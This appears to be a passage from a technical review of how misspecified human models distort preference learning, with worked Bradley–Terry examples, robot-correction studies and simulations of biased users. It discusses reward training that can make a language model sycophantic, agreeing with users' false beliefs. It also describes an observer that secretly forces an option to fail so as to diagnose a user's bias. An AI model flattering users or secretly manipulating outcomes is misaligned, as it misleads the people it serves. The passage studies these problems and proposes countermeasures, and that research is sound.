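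When the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections exactly when the log-odds of raters preferring them to corrections are positive on average. This relationship can fail when the model doesn't hold. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers, A and B, and two corrections, C and D. The table shows how often raters prefer each agreeing answer to each correction.

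| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 13% |
| B | 36% | 98% |

The language model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Weighted by these probabilities, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mainly because B almost always beats D. Yet the fitted scores of the agreeing answers are on average 0.07 lower than those of the corrections, because the Bradley–Terry fit matches overall win rates and agreeing answers win only 48% of these comparisons. No scores could fit the choices exactly, since raters usually prefer D to C and C to B, but B to D. The misfit reduces sycophancy in this example, but would cause it if the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" were swapped.

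Shapira and colleagues also prove that a strong enough preference among raters remains in the fitted model even when the model fits imperfectly. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 3 percentage points on average, the preference remains when its average log-odds are above 0.33. That corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 58% of the time.

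They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test this, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which users and models often express only indirectly. They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers.

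### Raters under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing working conditions could change what a rater rewards, for example by making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer to a comforting one 70% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If three quarters of the labels come from strained raters, the careful answer wins only 47.5% of comparisons and gets the lower score. Collecting more labels under the same conditions increases the reward model's confidence in this ranking. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem, since the preferences of people who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction.

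The numbers are invented because the paper reports no measurements of this effect, only a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that there is much less evidence about people who compare answers. Preference datasets also rarely record how long raters had been working or what they had seen before.

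### Good rankings from a false model

Bradley–Terry can rank answers correctly even when raters don't follow its formula. If all raters agree on how good each answer is, usually pick the better one, and never become less likely to pick it as the difference in quality grows, then better answers have higher average win rates. The fitted scores then put the answers in the right order, as long as the comparisons cover all pairs equally.

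For example, suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and raters pick the better of any two 80% of the time, however close their values. The average win rates are 80%, 50% and 20%, and the fitted scores are about 0.97, 0 and −0.97. The scores rank the answers correctly but space them evenly, even though the first two are much closer in value than the last two.

A system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores, because the distances determine how much more likely each answer becomes. They also matter when an action has uncertain results, as in the gamble with a prize of 9 or 11.

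The best evidence from real people for this defence comes from the delivery game. Summed reward described the participants' choices less well than regret did, but it still led to near-optimal driving once it had 180 preferences. However, this result used a fix for the zero-point problem, and Knox and colleagues report that the model did catastrophically badly without it. In the later simulations, treating advantages as rewards was not ruinous on average, but it often made systems seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the summed-reward assumption is safe.

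The defence works for mistakes about how reliably raters pick the better answer. It doesn't work if raters respond to something other than quality, such as a tidy report or agreement with the user, because the win rates are then misleading. The success of chatbots trained this way is weak evidence that raters aren't misled, since the people who judge the finished product can be fooled in the same ways.

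## Whether the data can reveal a wrong model

A learner can detect that its model of a person is wrong if the person's behaviour looks odd under every reward function it considers, as happened when it assumed that Ghosal and colleagues' extreme optimists were noisily rational. But if a wrong reward function explains the behaviour well, as happened with extremely short-sighted people, the learner has no evidence of the error.

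### Behaviour that nothing explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. The robot's candidate reward functions can depend on the cup's height above the table but not on its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup closer to the table. It compares the candidates with one another without checking whether any of them explains the push.

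Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways is a wasteful way to lower an arm, which suggests that the person wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues measure this with the rationality parameter β. Let D be the effort of the actual push minus the effort of the easiest push with the same effect on the features the robot knows, where effort is the square of the force. Under noisy rationality, the probability of the push is proportional to

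β^(k/2) × exp(−β × D)

where k is the number of directions in which a person can push. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the β that fits best:

β = k / (2D)

Suppose people can push only down or sideways, so k is 2, and the robot knows only about height.

| Push | Effort | Easiest push with the same effect on height | D | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 0.25 | 4 |
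| 1 down, 3 sideways | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of the arm's movement, then varied which features the robot knew about. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.0017). From these examples, the robot calculates the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows, and multiplies its usual change to the reward function estimate by that probability.

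Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Estimating β brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the correct ones (p = 0.001) when its model lacked the feature being corrected, and made no difference when the model included it. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense because a low β only keeps the robot from learning something false, and provides no information about what the person wanted instead.

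*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot applies Bayes' rule to every combination of reward function and β, with the scale of the rewards fixed so that values of β are comparable. If every reward function fits best with a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input and carry on, or act on its updated beliefs, which a low β keeps close to the prior.

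In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward functions could include only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward function with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the reward functions could not represent, β was low for every reward function.

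The method was also sometimes confident in a wrong explanation and sometimes unsure when the robot had the right feature. From a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. In another task, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's version of this feature favoured lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could look unclear to the robot. Pooling all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer in this task. In the laptop case, pooling made the robot less confident, but it still slightly favoured the laptop.

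A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the learner is wrong about how the person plans. A wrong model can also produce a high β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that errors are harder to detect with a richer set of reward functions, because one of the functions is more likely to fit by accident. A learner that considered every possible reward function would never infer a low β, since under one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, everything a person does is exactly what they want.

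### Wrong models that fit perfectly

A model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong, as the two accounts of random choice that Kang proves equivalent show. Suppose someone drinks coffee 73% of the time and tea the other 27%. Their cravings may vary from day to day, or they may like variety. Both accounts fit the choices exactly, and under both, coffee is worth 1 point more than tea.

An assistant that has to bring a drink without asking should still act differently in the two cases. Let tea be worth 0. If the person has cravings that the assistant can't see, always bringing coffee is worth 1 on average, while a random mix in the person's usual proportions is worth only 0.73. If the person likes variety, the mix is better than coffee every day, because it is worth 1.31 (0.73 for the drinks and 0.58 for the variety). The assistant couldn't learn which to bring from any test of how well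 the two accounts fit the person's choices.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about biased perception. In its setup, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as news sources or study methods, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for exploring. In each round, they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and choose the option with the highest rate.

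An unbiased user sees every result correctly. A biased user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An observer, such as an AI assistant, sees which options the user takes but not the results.

If an option truly succeeds with probability μ, the biased user perceives a success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Now imagine an unbiased user for whom the same option really does succeed with probability ν. If the two users start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. If they take the same option, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs and next choices also have the same probabilities. The same holds in every later round. Any given sequence of choices is therefore equally likely to come from either user, and an observer who initially gives each a 50% chance will stay at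 50% however many choices they see.

The table shows one of the simulated pairs, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15.

| Option | True success rate for the biased user | True success rate for the matching unbiased user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 51% |
| D | 35% | 36% |

This particular bias is fairly harmless because it shrinks the differences between options but keeps them in the same order. An assistant that failed to detect it would still identify the best option. The order reverses whenever v is larger than u. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which Biechy and colleagues also tested, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time seems to succeed 75% of the time. The user comes to favour the worse option and behaves exactly like someone for whom that option is better.

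Biechy and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on 10,000 simulated histories of each type of user, with up to 800 choices per history. Both classifiers, and an estimate of the best possible rule, had an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003, no better than chance. The theorem guaranteed this result, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about people.

### Seeing results and causing failures

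The users in each pair make the same choices but get different results. In the table, option C succeeds 60% of the time for the biased user and 51% of the time for the unbiased one. An observer who knew these two rates would need to see about 180 results from option C, on average, to become 95% sure which user was choosing.

The theorem therefore depends on the observer knowing little about the world, because it compares a biased user in one world with an unbiased user in another. If the observer knew the true success rates, perhaps from other people's results, the user's choices alone would carry information about the bias.

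An observer can also intervene. Biechy and colleagues consider confirmation bias, which makes a user more likely to mistake an option's failure for a success when they already think highly of that option. Suppose the user believes that an option succeeds 83% of the time, and the observer secretly makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user's estimate falls to 23%, so they will probably switch to another option. A biased user who sees every failure as a success raises their estimate to 95% and keeps choosing it.

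In the simulations, forcing the user to take the option 16 times, and making it fail each time, was enough for an observer to identify the type of user from their next choice about 95% of the time. A gentler version let the user choose freely and made the option fail only when they chose it. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced about 10 forced failures on average instead of 16.

These figures come from an extreme bias. At the start of the test, the simulated user recognised only about 3 in 10,000 failures. Weaker biases took longer to detect, and at some settings 600 rounds were not enough to detect them.

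The forced failures also target a different bias from the one in the theorem. If a user's misperception doesn't depend on their beliefs and they never mistake a failure for a success (v = 0), forced failures look the same to both users and can't distinguish them. If v is above 0, forced failures do distinguish them, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many it would take. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone. They consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and think designers should never fabricate outcomes. Safer tests would show consenting people real evidence they can check, with little at stake.

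Detecting confirmation bias matters because the bias may never go away. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users were still choosing an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. Their initial beliefs had favoured the worse option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people eventually discover what is best for them. A learner that made this assumption would mistake the worse option for the best one.

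### More environments, better questions and mixed feedback

Designers have less drastic ways to get more informative data. Their effect depends on whether the learner has too little data, several reward functions that fit the data equally well, or a wrong model of the human.

| Method | Too little data | Several fitting reward functions | Wrong human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the person in several environments | No special benefit | Helps if the environments differ enough | Exposes errors whose effects vary between environments |
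| Ask about features that earlier teaching left unclear | Reduces the number of answers needed | Helps with those features | Corrects only errors the designer has foreseen |
| Mix kinds of feedback | Helps if one kind is easy to give | Helps if one kind reveals what another hides | Exposes errors that affect one kind but not another |

The waypoint example shows how a second environment can expose a wrong model. With the goal three steps away, a learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.94 could fit the choices perfectly by valuing the goal at 1.94 instead of 2. If the goal then moves to ten steps away, the learner predicts the person will choose it 58% of the time, but they choose it only 54%.

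A learner that can adjust its discount factor could now correct both errors. From the choices, it can work out that the goal's Q-value is 1.661 at three steps and 1.077 at ten. The ratio, 0.648, must equal γ⁷, which gives γ = 0.94 and a value of 2 for the goal. But the difference between 58% and 54% is small, so the learner would need nearly 900 choices at the new distance to be 95% sure that γ is 0.94 rather than 0.95. The calculation also assumes that the learner knows β and the waypoint's value, and that the person plans the same way at both distances.

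*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once when they teach a robot. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander. A robot that assumes the teacher paid equal attention to both will draw false conclusions about the teacher's preferences.

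Their robot uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify which features people taught well and which they neglected, and it uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have values near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two movements that should give it the most information. Since it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, the movements differ mainly in those.

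In simulations, this gave results 13% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs significantly improved the inferred reward function, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so this study did not test whether the robot could identify them. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had worse starting beliefs.

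Merker and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining comparisons that people make by different standards. Each standard can give the learner information that the other doesn't. For example, someone who judges by summed reward can tell a learner that winning the lottery is better than losing, and someone who judges by regret can tell it that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

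A conflict between two kinds of feedback can also show that a human model is wrong, but it can't show which one. If a smoker's choices suggest that they like smoking and their words suggest that they want to quit, the learner may have the wrong model of their choices or of their speech. If the same mistake affects both kinds of feedback, the two may not conflict. For example, a rater who believes that tidy reports come with working programs will prefer tidy reports in comparisons and praise them in words.

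### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to make people behave as the human model assumes instead of correcting the model. Merker and colleagues do this to some extent by telling people what to focus on. However, in simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, results improved for a few comparisons and then got worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

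Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the game with the delivery van to test three ways of getting people to judge clips by summed reward or by regret. They showed people the relevant number for each clip, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage summed reward, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended standard.

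| Intervention | Intended standard | People (intervention, control) | Match in the control group | Match with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Summed reward | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
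| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the number had large effects, but it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is supposed to infer. Training worked well within the same game. Rewording the question is the easiest method, but it had a significant effect only for summed reward. In a version of the game that involved chance, ten people per group answered reworded questions. Neither wording significantly moved answers towards its intended standard, and one significantly moved them towards regret, which it was not meant to encourage.

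The control groups' preferences already matched regret better than summed reward, which left less room for improvement. The samples were also small and selective. The researchers discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment because those people had misunderstood the game or not paid attention. Ordinary raters might therefore respond less well to the training or rewording.

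Answers that fitted the learner's model better usually produced better reward functions, but training people to judge by summed reward was an exception. It made their answers fit the model much better, yet the learned reward functions often led to poor driving. The likely cause is the zero-point problem. The randomly chosen clips rarely showed one path ending before the other, so several reward functions still fitted the answers. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path did end first improved the results.

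One objection is that these methods may change the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to answer. They also address the possibility that the interventions worked by teaching people the game's rewards better. All participants had learned the rewards beforehand, and the researchers excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test. Better knowledge of the rewards should also have made one group's answers fit both standards best. Instead, when the researchers showed people the number or trained them within the same game, each group's answers fitted its own standard best.

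This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but the researchers had assigned the rewards, so they could not test whether the methods affect people's own values. After training in the original game, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward, so some people were probably giving answers they disagreed with. A learner can still use such answers if people calculate the sums correctly, which they could do in the game because every coin and sheep had a known value. Outside the game, raters would have to add up values they have never put numbers on, and nobody would know the correct total to check their answers against.
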